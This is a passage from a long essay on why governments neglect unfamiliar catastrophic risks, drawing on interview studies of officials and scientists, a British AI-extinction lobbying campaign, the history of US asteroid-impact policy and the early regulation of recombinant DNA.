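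One interviewee had tried to interest decision-makers in the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). This person thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that officials who manage more ordinary risks would find it "too far out". The interviewee suggested the term "tail end risk mitigation" instead, because it is closer to the terms officials already use. In statistics, the tail of a distribution contains its rare and extreme outcomes.

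The former civil servant who worried about seeming like a doomsday prepper was more hopeful, and thought a general might listen in three to five years. Several interviewees said that speeches and articles by famous policy figures had a lot of influence. Nathan and Hyams cite as an example a 2018 article on AI in *The Atlantic* by former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Kissinger was not a computer scientist, so his article was probably influential because of his standing with officials.

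### How much they blamed on ridicule

The interviewees seem to have attributed only a little of the neglect to ridicule. In the published account, only the "too far out" and "doomsday prepper" remarks are about seeming foolish, and a leader's fear is different from ridicule. Neither speaker described anyone losing a job or a grant. The former civil servant also blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

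Others talked about incentives and power. A senior epidemiologist said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding, partly because governments treat each emergency as a one-off. An international civil servant said that UN agencies respond to the news cycle, mandates from member states and rival agencies competing for their budgets. A health security specialist doubted that states would keep agreements to share supplies in a crisis, because voters would punish any government that did not put its own citizens first. Nathan and Hyams's list of obstacles includes short-term incentives, economic and strategic competition, and policy language, but not ridicule. They think catastrophic risks often drop off the agenda "almost by accident", because officials are overstretched.

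Pandemics have many precedents and hardly anyone finds them bizarre, yet the interviewees thought that governments were neglecting them too. In late 2019 the epidemiologist predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster. If shortages of time and money were enough to make governments neglect a familiar danger, they could also explain much of the neglect of strange ones, though ridicule might still make it worse.

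Firmer conclusions are hard to draw from a sample like this. Referrals got Nathan and Hyams into offices that would have ignored a stranger, but people tend to recommend others who share their interests, so they probably wouldn't suggest an official who finds the subject laughable. Even a random sample of 16 could miss a fairly common view. If one official in ten held it, there would be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did.

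Someone who has failed to persuade a minister may prefer to blame ridicule rather than weaknesses in the proposal. The interviews therefore show that some insiders fear ridicule, but they don't show how often that fear changes a decision.

### Scientists who think their colleagues don't care

Researchers who develop risky technologies are a likely source of early warnings, so their silence would matter. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) reports interviews with 15 researchers in AI and biotechnology, most of them in the United States. Many preferred building things to thinking about policy, which Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset". One senior AI researcher found governance both "boring" and "distressing". Some also noted that technical work pays much better than policy work. Boredom and lower pay would also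 keep scientists away from policy on ordinary risks.

Many interviewees also said they were unusual among their colleagues in caring about policy. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, perhaps because each stays quiet when the others do. Or the colleagues may really be indifferent, and the study may have attracted people who like to discuss policy. Fifteen interviews can't show which is right.

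In their paper, Nathan and Hyams come closest to discussing the giggle factor when they remark that the governance of catastrophic risk is "either easily dismissed, or the domain of a band of obsessives". They base this mainly on psychological research into rare, extreme risks. The remark is their own interpretation, and they don't attribute it to the scientists.

### The advice to say "pandemic"

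In 2017 a team at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed 44 experts to learn how to talk persuasively about "global catastrophic biological risks", biological events that could harm the whole species or radically change civilisation. The experts came from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including the life sciences, security policy and the history of plagues. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) reports that the phrase itself drew more criticism than praise.

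Only some of the criticism was about strangeness. One expert worried that the word "catastrophe" would make listeners "roll their eyes" and assume the speaker was "in the business of the apocalypse". Others found the phrase clumsy and hard to translate, or thought it would sound like a rich country's worry in places where malaria and tuberculosis kill children now. One said policymakers would give up on such scenarios because they seem "way-too-hard". Policymakers who react this way may take the warning seriously but think nothing can be done.

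Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommend using "pandemic" as a familiar stand-in for the whole class of risks. They also advise presenting the problem as solvable, proposing specific steps, and pointing out everyday benefits. Better disease surveillance, for example, helps with cholera today and would help with something much worse later. Their interviewees suggested talking to finance ministries about jobs and economic output, and to security officials about unstable borders.

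A minority disagreed. One expert warned that catastrophic risks "won't get funded" if people treat them as routine, and another compared preparing for a rainy day in Florida with preparing for a hurricane. This worry is reasonable because an official who hears that ordinary health spending also protects against catastrophe may decide that the existing budget is enough.

The recommendations rest on what experts believed would persuade people, and the team did not test them on policymakers. The team interviewed 20 people who had raised earlier alarms, including about bioterrorism. Those campaigners had more influence when they offered solutions along with the threat. But they struggled to convince policymakers until the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which may have mattered more than the wording. One scientist who had worked on nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause)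 expected ridicule for going beyond research into advocacy. Such ridicule could harm a career, but it would be a response to taking sides, however plausible the risk.

### Does a new name change what gets done?

Renaming works best when the familiar risk and the strange one need the same response. The Johns Hopkins experts thought natural and engineered outbreaks largely did once they had begun. Surveillance, vaccines and strong hospitals help whether a pathogen came from a bat or a laboratory. But to prevent natural outbreaks, the experts mostly suggested better hygiene and infection control on pig and poultry farms, while for engineered ones they suggested tighter laboratory security, more caution in funding research and support for whistle-blowers. A health ministry could run an excellent pandemic programme without taking any of the measures suggested for engineered outbreaks.

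Schoch-Spana and colleagues want "pandemic" to cover engineered pathogens too, and warn that thinking only about natural ones could leave society "flatfooted". But people may not understand the word that broadly. When the researchers asked experts for examples of a biological catastrophe, most named natural pandemics such as the Black Death or the influenza of 1918, and officials would probably do the same. "Tail end risk mitigation" is even vaguer, and a department could spend its whole budget for it on familiar risks such as floods.

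An AI bill written around familiar threats could leave out stranger ones. Senator Ted Cruz, who was working on an AI safety bill with two other US senators, said that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. A law limited to those threats might stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon but do nothing about a system that escapes human control. Cruz may consider weapons the greater danger, so his wording isn't evidence that anyone relabelled AI takeover to make it respectable.

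Sometimes a risk gets funding without anyone senior accepting the strange argument for it. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had persuaded a high-ranking aide to a member of Congress that part of the subject deserved more attention. Together they changed a few words in a directive so that a significant sum would go to research on the ethics of the problem. According to the interviewee, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. On the uptake scale, this is dedicated money (step 3) with no public debate.

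Nathan and Hyams think such quiet methods suit risks that officials have overlooked. They expect the methods to work less well when elections or competition between states hinder action, because overcoming those obstacles takes wide public support. Blunt talk of global catastrophe may help build that support, even though it puts off officials. If so, advocates can't use the same language with the public and officials, and a politician may hear the public version first.

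### A campaign that kept the word "extinction"

Campaigners in Britain have done roughly the opposite of what the interviewees advised. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), asks lawmakers to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls showing the statement early on to several members of Parliament and their staff, who all said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

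So people who knew Parliament well were wrong about what their colleagues would publicly endorse. This is a reason to be careful with the Warwick and Johns Hopkins interviews, where the worries about language were also mostly predictions of how someone else would react. Those predictions may also have been wrong, or they may have been right in 2019 but out of date by 2026.

The campaign's growth is consistent with a fear of standing out. According to García Martínez, the first signatures were the hardest to get because taking a stance seemed riskier then, and recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 people had signed. The campaign also grew for more mundane reasons. Signatories introduced their colleagues, constituents sent emails, and sexualised deepfakes made AI's harms harder to ignore.

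The statement backs up its extinction warning by attributing it to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs. It also says that superintelligence would compromise "national and global security" and asks for regulation. García Martínez explained in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that this was deliberate. A campaigner who asserts on their own authority that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, whereas a politician shown a list of famous signatories wants to know why those people are worried. No matching group of lawmakers saw the statement without the word "extinction", so we can't tell whether the word deterred any from signing.

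The 2025 post, like the former civil servant, says the main obstacle is lack of time. It adds that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor an idea is stupid, so ControlAI measures support by signatures rather than compliments. Another first-hand account, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, also describes the staffers as open-minded but with about a hundred other priorities. Some of the resistance campaigners meet comes from suspicion of motives. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy often treat talk of artificial general intelligence as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy" (quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). British lawmakers also sometimes told García Martínez that technology bosses were exaggerating to attract investment.

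lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that by May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, about 9% of the members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterwards. The assessment comes from members of a group allied with ControlAI, who declare the conflict of interest. Signing is also much easier than legislating. The MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, but it is a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

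A risk can be renamed without changing the proposed response, as in an amendment that Sobel drafted with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister have data centres or AI models switched off during an "AI security or operational emergency". lgonza reports that the text defines such an emergency by disruption to infrastructure, damage to national security or large-scale harm to human life. A minister could use that power against an AI system that had escaped control, although the definition does not mention extinction.

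### Newer evidence from officials

More recent interview studies of AI policymakers are also small, and some cover less exotic subjects. *Regulating Reality* (2025) draws on interviews with ten policymakers from North America and Europe, again recruited through referrals, about AI-generated images and video. Studies like this can show how officials think about regulation, but they don't test whether officials are embarrassed to mention extinction.

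A 2026 survey is more relevant to the claim that senior leaders find catastrophic risks too far out. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, questioned 111 national security practitioners between April and July, including retired generals and former under secretaries. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that over half put the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they would accept. Most also expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years.

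The sample was not typical of government, since 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) discloses that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. Even so, the respondents included the kind of senior officer the former civil servant had been nervous about approaching. AI had advanced enormously since that interview, so their answers can't show whether such officers would have dismissed the idea in 2019. The survey also doesn't show how many of the respondents who worry about losing control of AI would say so in a meeting.

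## Asteroid impacts: from ridicule to a funded programme

In about 25 years, asteroid impacts went from a private worry among a few scientists to the subject of a permanent government programme. Clark Chapman, a planetary astronomer and one of those scientists, finished a history of the early years in 1998. He was not neutral, because he wanted more money for asteroid searches, although he had received no funding to study the hazard himself. But he often gives mundane reasons for setbacks where ridicule would have made a better story, which makes his account more credible when he does blame ridicule.

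### An unfinished report, a rejected abstract and a vice president

A few scientists described the danger long before anyone in government discussed it. A Harvard astronomer wrote about it in 1941, and in the late 1960s an engineering class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid on course for Earth. Chapman writes that the class project "led nowhere". In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues published evidence that an asteroid about six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. That same summer, some of NASA's outside advisers suggested that the agency investigate the present-day hazard.

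The geologist Eugene Shoemaker chaired a NASA workshop on asteroid impacts at Snowmass, Colorado, in July 1981. The participants, who included Chapman, estimated how often dangerous impacts occur and discussed destroying an incoming asteroid with nuclear explosives. Over the following months they drafted a 90-page report, which NASA never released.

Some people later suspected that NASA had buried the report because of the nuclear proposals. Chapman interviewed Shoemaker, several other participants and the NASA official responsible, and concluded that Shoemaker had taken on too much work and never finished the report. One participant's worry that nuclear weapons in space would upset the Cold War balance caused some of the delay, but nobody seems to have held the report back because it sounded silly.

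Ridicule, or the fear of it, may have played more of a part in 1988. Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, submitted an abstract on the modern hazard to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they thought the topic would distort the rational discussion they hoped to have about the dinosaurs and other turning points in evolution. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk. Most scientists outside palaeontology were coming to accept that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, so the organisers can't have found the mechanism absurd. They may have feared that talk of a future catastrophe would make their field look less serious, or just wanted people to stick to the subject.

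The clearest case of mockery involved Vice President Dan Quayle, who expressed concern about asteroids in a speech to the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Columnists and humorists made fun of him. Chapman reports, as hearsay, that Quayle was angry with Pete Worden, the aide who had arranged the speech. Such ridicule and anger might teach officials to avoid a subject. But the press was already mocking Quayle about other things, and a more respected politician might have given the same speech without trouble. Worden also kept promoting asteroid work inside the Defense Department for years.

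### How Congress came to ask

In March 1989 an asteroid perhaps half a kilometre wide passed about 430,000 miles from Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after its closest approach. A NASA press release implied that the asteroid would have hit Earth if it had arrived six hours earlier, which exaggerated the danger because its orbit did not quite cross Earth's. The story made headlines around the world, and that June Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staffers on the hazard.

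One of them was Terry Dawson, who worked on the House science committee for Representative George Brown, a California Democrat with a physics degree who chaired the committee for part of the 1990s. AIAA's position paper *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (April 1990) cited the 1989 flyby and warned of a disaster "of unprecedented proportions". The engineers lobbied for a better search. At Brown's request, Dawson then added a passage to the committee's September 1990 text on NASA's authorisation bill. The passage directed NASA to carry out two studies, one to plan a much faster search for asteroids and the other to examine ways of deflecting or destroying them.

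So a risk that newspapers were laughing at reached step 2 of the uptake scale, an official study, without any disaster. Brown was its sponsor, and according to Chapman, the staffer Dawson kept the topic before Congress until 1995. Morrison thanked Dawson in print more than a decade later. After Brown died in 1999, NASA wrote in its obituary that he had been the strongest supporter in Congress of the asteroid search and had taken a personal interest in the hazard. His interest may have mattered more than what most members thought of asteroids, since a passage like this needs only a committee's consent.

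### Putting asteroids on the same scale as earthquakes

The text that Dawson added argued that impacts were extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was prudent to assess the threat. Scientists made the same argument with numbers. At Snowmass, Chapman and a few others had tried to describe the hazard in terms that people could compare with other natural disasters. The basic sum is:

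expected deaths per year = deaths per impact ÷ years between impacts

*Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) estimates that an impact large enough to ruin harvests worldwide happens once or twice every million years. If one occurs every 500,000 years and kills 1.5 billion people, a quarter of the roughly six billion alive in about 2000, the average toll is 3,000 deaths a year. Each person's annual risk of dying from an impact is then one in two million. Morrison's own figure is one in a million, or perhaps two or three times lower, which he compares with the risk from severe storms and earthquakes, or from one return flight.

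The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well.

| Deaths per impact | Years between impacts | Expected deaths per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 billion | 500,000 | 6,000 |
| 1.5 billion | 500,000 | 3,000 |
| 1.5 billion | 1,000,000 | 1,500 |
| 500 million | 1,000,000 | 500 |

The highest figure would apply if an asteroid one kilometre wide were enough to cause a global famine, because Chapman estimates that objects above that size hit Earth about every 100,000 years. Morrison thinks the threshold is nearer two kilometres, but says it depends on how much dust an impact would throw up, how crops would respond and, above all, how civilisation would cope. In the 1998 history, Chapman puts the toll at hundreds of deaths a year, close to the lowest figure in the table. Two scientists who worked closely together gave estimates that differ by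 about a factor of ten. Either estimate would put asteroids in the same range as some familiar hazards, which was the comparison the astronomers wanted.

Searching for asteroids lowers the expected death toll, though not how often impacts happen, by showing which asteroids will miss. Once astronomers have calculated that an asteroid will not hit Earth in the next century or so, they can leave it out of the estimate. If they have found 90% of the large asteroids and all of those will miss, the expected toll falls from 3,000 deaths a year to about 300. At 95%, roughly where the search stands now, it falls to 150. Morrison's estimate for a 90% survey is lower, at about 100 deaths a year, probably because telescopes find the biggest asteroids first. When the search had found nearly 60% of asteroids above one kilometre, it had already found more than 70% of those above two kilometres. If astronomers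 found an asteroid on a collision course, they would know the date of the impact, so an annual average would no longer be useful.

A yearly average is an odd way to describe a hazard that kills almost nobody in almost every century. Morrison calls it "meaningless to most people", and many of the Oregon students who answered Slovic's poll had trouble even with the average interval between impacts. The published figure also can't have persuaded Congress to ask for the studies, because Chapman and Morrison's technical paper did not appear until 1994. *Nature* published it after *Science* refused to send it to reviewers, a decision that Chapman says *Science* never properly explained.

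### Spaceguard and the Los Alamos meeting

Morrison chaired the first of the two studies that Congress had requested. His committee proposed six telescopes around the world with 2.5-metre mirrors, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. In the version of its report that NASA published, the committee estimated that this network would cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. It called the project Spaceguard, after a similar scheme in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*.

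The second study began with a meeting in early 1992 at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The prominent participants included Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood. Both had promoted the Strategic Defense Initiative, the "Star Wars" programme to shoot down Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and critics suspected that the programme's scientists were looking for a new enemy.

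The meeting gave them good reason to be suspicious. Wood and some colleagues had argued that very small asteroids, which arrive often, were a great danger. Chapman calls this analysis technically flawed, because such objects burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. But small, frequent objects are much like incoming missiles, and many speakers had prepared talks on shooting them down with Star Wars technology. Others proposed using antimatter. Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more curious. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read, "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" Chapman asked the organisers not to list him as an author of the report.

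People who took the asteroid threat seriously also had reason to oppose action against it. The astronomer Carl Sagan accepted that impacts were a serious danger, but feared that plans to deflect asteroids would undermine treaties against nuclear weapons in space. He also warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it, which he and his co-authors called the deflection dilemma. He even questioned whether astronomers should keep searching, in case the military overreacted to what they found. Governments could also misuse the hazard. In 1996 the *New York Times* reported that Chinese officials were resisting a ban on nuclear tests because bombs might be needed against asteroids.

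### What Chapman blames on laughter, and what on other things

NASA gave Congress brief, watered-down accounts of both studies in the spring of 1993. It printed few copies and issued no press release. It had reportedly found $1.5 million for better searches, but it awarded less than $500,000. NASA also rejected the plan for several large new telescopes.

Chapman attributes NASA's distance from the subject "at least partly" to the giggle factor and the controversy over Teller, but does not say how much each contributed. He also gives an unrelated reason, which is that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge of space science, saw work on the hazard as competing with the basic research he favoured. Other planetary astronomers felt much the same. Money for the searches came mainly from a research programme worth about $10 million a year, and many of the scientists competing for it thought cataloguing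 asteroids for public safety was not basic science.

The giggle factor explains less of Chapman's account than one might expect. He blames it for Quayle's embarrassment and for part of NASA's reluctance in the early 1990s. He attributes the loss of the Snowmass report to an overworked chairman, the distrust after Los Alamos mainly to weapons politics, and several later refusals to tight budgets. Some of these causes are hard to separate, however. Antimatter weapons sound ridiculous as well as militaristic, and a manager who thinks a subject is undignified may find it easier to say that it is not basic science. Huntress gave Congress the basic-science reason, but an official would probably have done so even if he also found the subject undignified.

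Felicity Mellor, a scholar of science communication, makes a different criticism of the astronomers. *Colliding Worlds* (Mellor, 2007) argues that they described asteroids through stories in which technology saves the world, and that such stories need heroes to destroy the approaching threat. Mellor argues that this drew the astronomers towards weapons scientists, who could supply that ending, and so helped to make the idea of war in space more legitimate. If this is right, the resemblance to science fiction attracted laughter and also influenced what the scientists thought should be done.

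Part of Chapman's account supports Mellor. The astronomers kept meeting the weapons scientists after Los Alamos, in Sicily in 1993 and at the Air Force Space Command in 1994, and Morrison wrote a book chapter with Teller. Yet Morrison and Chapman had argued at Los Alamos against the talk of small asteroids, and the Spaceguard committee asked only for telescopes. A more practical explanation for the contacts is that the armed forces had rockets, money and good telescopes. In the 1990s the military contributed far more to finding asteroids than to destroying them, and by mid-1998 an asteroid search run by a military-funded laboratory was making more than half of the world's discoveries.

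### Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994

In July 1994 about twenty pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as Earth that people could see through small telescopes. The Shoemakers had found the comet with David Levy in 1993, when, according to Chapman, they received no money from NASA. The Space Review argues that without this event American policy on finding asteroids would have advanced "far more slowly, if at all".

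Before the last fragment had hit Jupiter, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids, and NASA put Shoemaker in charge of the committee. Later that year the House passed a bill that would have required NASA to catalogue within ten years, as far as practicable, all objects over one kilometre wide on Earth-crossing orbits. The bill never reached the president, according to The Space Review.

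The plan did no better at first. Shoemaker was again too busy, and the committee's report was nearly a year late. It proposed a ten-year search that would cost about $60 million and find two-thirds of the threatening objects. NASA sent the report to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search because money was short. By then the public had lost interest in the comet. The Republicans had also taken control of Congress, and although the parties did not disagree about asteroids, Dawson was no longer there. Congress held no hearings on the report.

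This is strong evidence against the simple account that the comet ended the ridicule and action followed. Politicians were interested and the event was spectacular, but the costed plan was ready only after the policy window had closed. The 1992 Spaceguard report had given Shoemaker's committee a start, but the committee still had to do much of its work after the comet hit, which is the problem Cairney and Zahariadis describe. Chapman does not mention ridicule as a reason for the failure.

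The comet may still have had a slower effect. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history of the programme, NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast credit it with an impetus that "eventually" led to the 1998 programme. But other things also changed in those four years. Two bright comets passed through the inner solar system, and in 1997 NASA's managers, who were rethinking the agency's goals, put the risk of impacts high on a list of subjects concerning the destiny of humanity. The space science office then adopted the goal of finding 90% of hazardous asteroids over one kilometre wide within ten years, but received hardly any new money for it. Chapman heard that officials at NASA and the White House budget office had wrongly believed that the existing searches would be enough.

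### The false alarm of 1998

On 11 March 1998 astronomers announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in 2028 and might hit it. Others estimated the chance at more than one in a thousand. The story was on front pages around the world for a day, until better calculations lowered the estimate to zero.

The false alarm made Congress take the hazard more seriously, even though such an embarrassing mistake could easily have revived the giggle factor. Chapman thought it did hurt public confidence in astronomers' calculations. At a House space subcommittee hearing on 21 May, Brown and the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, criticised NASA for neglecting the hazard. According to Morrison, NASA formally adopted the one-kilometre goal at that hearing. In July, four months after the false alarm, NASA announced a Near-Earth Object Program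 Office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and promised to roughly double its spending on searches. Experts thought about twice the promised amount was needed.

Action thus came sooner after a false alarm that was corrected within a day than after a real collision that people had watched for a week. The false alarm came at a better time, because the proposals were ready by 1998. NASA already had a written goal, Shoemaker's committee had worked out how to meet it, and an official who wanted to do more had called a planning meeting for 17 March before the false alarm was announced. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, also came out that summer, so we can't attribute the action to the asteroid alone.

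Other countries had the same comet, false alarm and films, but few did as much as the United States. In 2000 a British government task force made 14 recommendations about the hazard. Morrison writes that by 2004 Britain had fully carried out only one, setting up a centre to educate the public. Australia had closed its search programme in 1996. Domestic sponsors such as Brown and Rohrabacher, and a large space agency they could push to act, probably explain more of the difference than how funny people found the risk.

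### Chelyabinsk, 2013

An asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia on 15 February 2013 with the force of 440,000 tons of TNT. It had approached from the direction of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes work poorly, and nobody had predicted it. According to the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' hearing briefing *From Detection to Deflection* (2025), the blast injured more than 1,600 people and did about $33 million of damage. Hundreds of videos show the explosion.

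In the year after the explosion, the White House asked Congress for $40.5 million for asteroid searches in 2014, nearly double the previous level, and Congress agreed in January 2014. The UN General Assembly approved an international network to share warnings in October 2013, and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions first met in February 2014. The blurb for Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), which NASA published, also links the explosion to the Planetary Defense Coordination Office, although NASA set up the office nearly three years later.

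The Space Review, in a review of the same book, attributes the rise in search spending, from less than $4 million a year in 2009 to $40 million in 2014, to a change in plans for human spaceflight rather than "a new recognition of the asteroid threat". President Obama had cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and wanted to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find suitable asteroids. The dates support this explanation for at least half of the increase. The budget request had already reached $20.4 million for 2012, before Chelyabinsk. Federal budget requests also take many months to prepare, so officials had probably drafted much of the 2014 request before the explosion. Chelyabinsk may have helped that request through Congress, but it is more likely to have caused the UN arrangements than the increase in spending.

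The Chelyabinsk explosion also seems to have made it easier to discuss nuclear deflection, which had been a public relations disaster in 1992. Green's law article *Planetary Defense* describes an unprecedented rise in political will after the explosion, with states paying more attention to nuclear explosives as a way to stop an asteroid.

### 2024 YR4, 2025

In late December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between 53 and 67 metres wide with about a 1% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further observations raised the estimate to 3.1% by 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size, then lowered it to 0.0004% before the end of the month.

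The estimated probability that an asteroid will hit Earth usually rises before it drops to almost nothing. At first the asteroid's possible paths cover a wide region of space that includes Earth. More observations shrink this region, and as long as Earth remains inside, it takes up a larger share of the region, so the probability tends to rise. The drop comes once Earth falls outside. People who don't know this may conclude that astronomers are raising false alarms.

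The House space subcommittee held a hearing on planetary defence on 15 May 2025, less than three months after the estimated impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked. Members mainly asked how far NASA had got with tasks Congress had already set. NASA's *National Policy and Planning* lists a report on the lessons of 2024 YR4 from the same month and a fuller assessment of the hazard from January 2026. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) argue in *Enabling planetary defense* that the episode showed the need for international agreements that are ready to use. These responses are modest, but a scare is less likely to produce a new programme when one exists, and in 2025 there was already an office to make the calculations and an international network to share them.

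### A legal mandate without the money

NASA reached the one-kilometre goal at the end of 2010, two years late. It never built the network of new telescopes proposed in 1992 and mostly refurbished old ones instead, as Landis and colleagues explain.

By then Congress had set a harder target. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Judged by expected deaths, the case for this search was much weaker than the case for the first. Morrison had estimated that impacts by asteroids under one kilometre cause at most a tenth of the risk from larger ones, and that finding them would cost at least ten times as much. Extending an accepted programme seems to have been easier than starting one with a far better return.

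The 2005 act was binding, but it did not produce the money. In 2007 NASA told Congress that "due to current budget constraints" it could not start a new programme. The search then had a budget of $4.1 million a year. *Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2008) records a hearing at which the subcommittee's chairman, Mark Udall, complained about a NASA witness who planned to say that the agency would gladly do more "if so directed by the President and Congress". Udall pointed out that the 2005 act had already directed it to do more. By this time nobody at NASA was calling the subject ridiculous, but the agency had other things to pay for and the White House had not asked for the money.

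NASA missed the 2020 deadline by a wide margin. By late 2024, astronomers had found about 44% of the objects over 140 metres. They had found under 8% of those over 50 metres, the class that includes 2024 YR4, and no law requires NASA to find them. In ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026), Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society attributes the missed goal mainly to a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes.

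Spending later grew to about $150 million a year by 2022, and Congress wrote NASA's planetary defence office into law that year. Much of the money went to the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), the first mission to try moving an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and changed its orbit. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so a small push years in advance can change an asteroid's arrival time enough to make it miss. The method uses no explosives, so it avoids most of the objections that followed Los Alamos.

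The next large project is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect asteroids by their heat, including dark ones that other telescopes miss. It should find at least two-thirds of the objects over 140 metres wide in a five-year survey. NASA had planned to launch it in 2026, but its 2023 budget proposal sharply cut the telescope's funding and delayed the launch by at least two years. The launch is now due by June 2028. NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected* (2026) shows the telescope's sunshade in a clean room in October 2026, so construction is well advanced.

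NASA's wider budget is less secure. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026) described the upheaval of 2025 as over, but Lachlan Brown's *In 2026 NASA flew astronauts around the Moon for the first time* (2026) reports that the White House then proposed some of the deepest cuts in NASA's history, most of them to science. Opinion surveys consistently put planetary defence among the public's highest priorities for NASA, according to the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics. But the planetary defence office is part of NASA's science directorate, and it still competes with planetary research for money, as the asteroid searches did when Huntress was in charge.

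## Recombinant DNA: scientists raise the alarm about their own work

In June 1973, some of the scientists developing recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, asked whether the technique might be dangerous. Three years later, in June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued federal guidelines for using it. No one was known to have been harmed, and the idea of a deadly microbe escaping from a laboratory sounded like the plot of a novel. In this case, the strangeness of the risk was not enough to keep the government from acting.

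### A letter, a pause and a conference

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published the first paper on recombinant DNA. He had used DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the tumour genes got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use in most of their experiments and also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure his staff were safe, so he held off on further work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

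By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) to give *E. coli* a gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference in New Hampshire that June voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the conference, wrote to the academy's president that the technique might eventually create new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They suggested a committee to study the problem.

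The academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that all of them observed the pause.

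NIH set up the committee that October, 16 months after the New Hampshire conference, bringing the risk to step 2 of the uptake scale (official study). In February 1975 about 150 scientists, some lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Most of the scientists wanted to resume work under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted protection to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, still had to wait.

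### Matching the laboratory to the hazard

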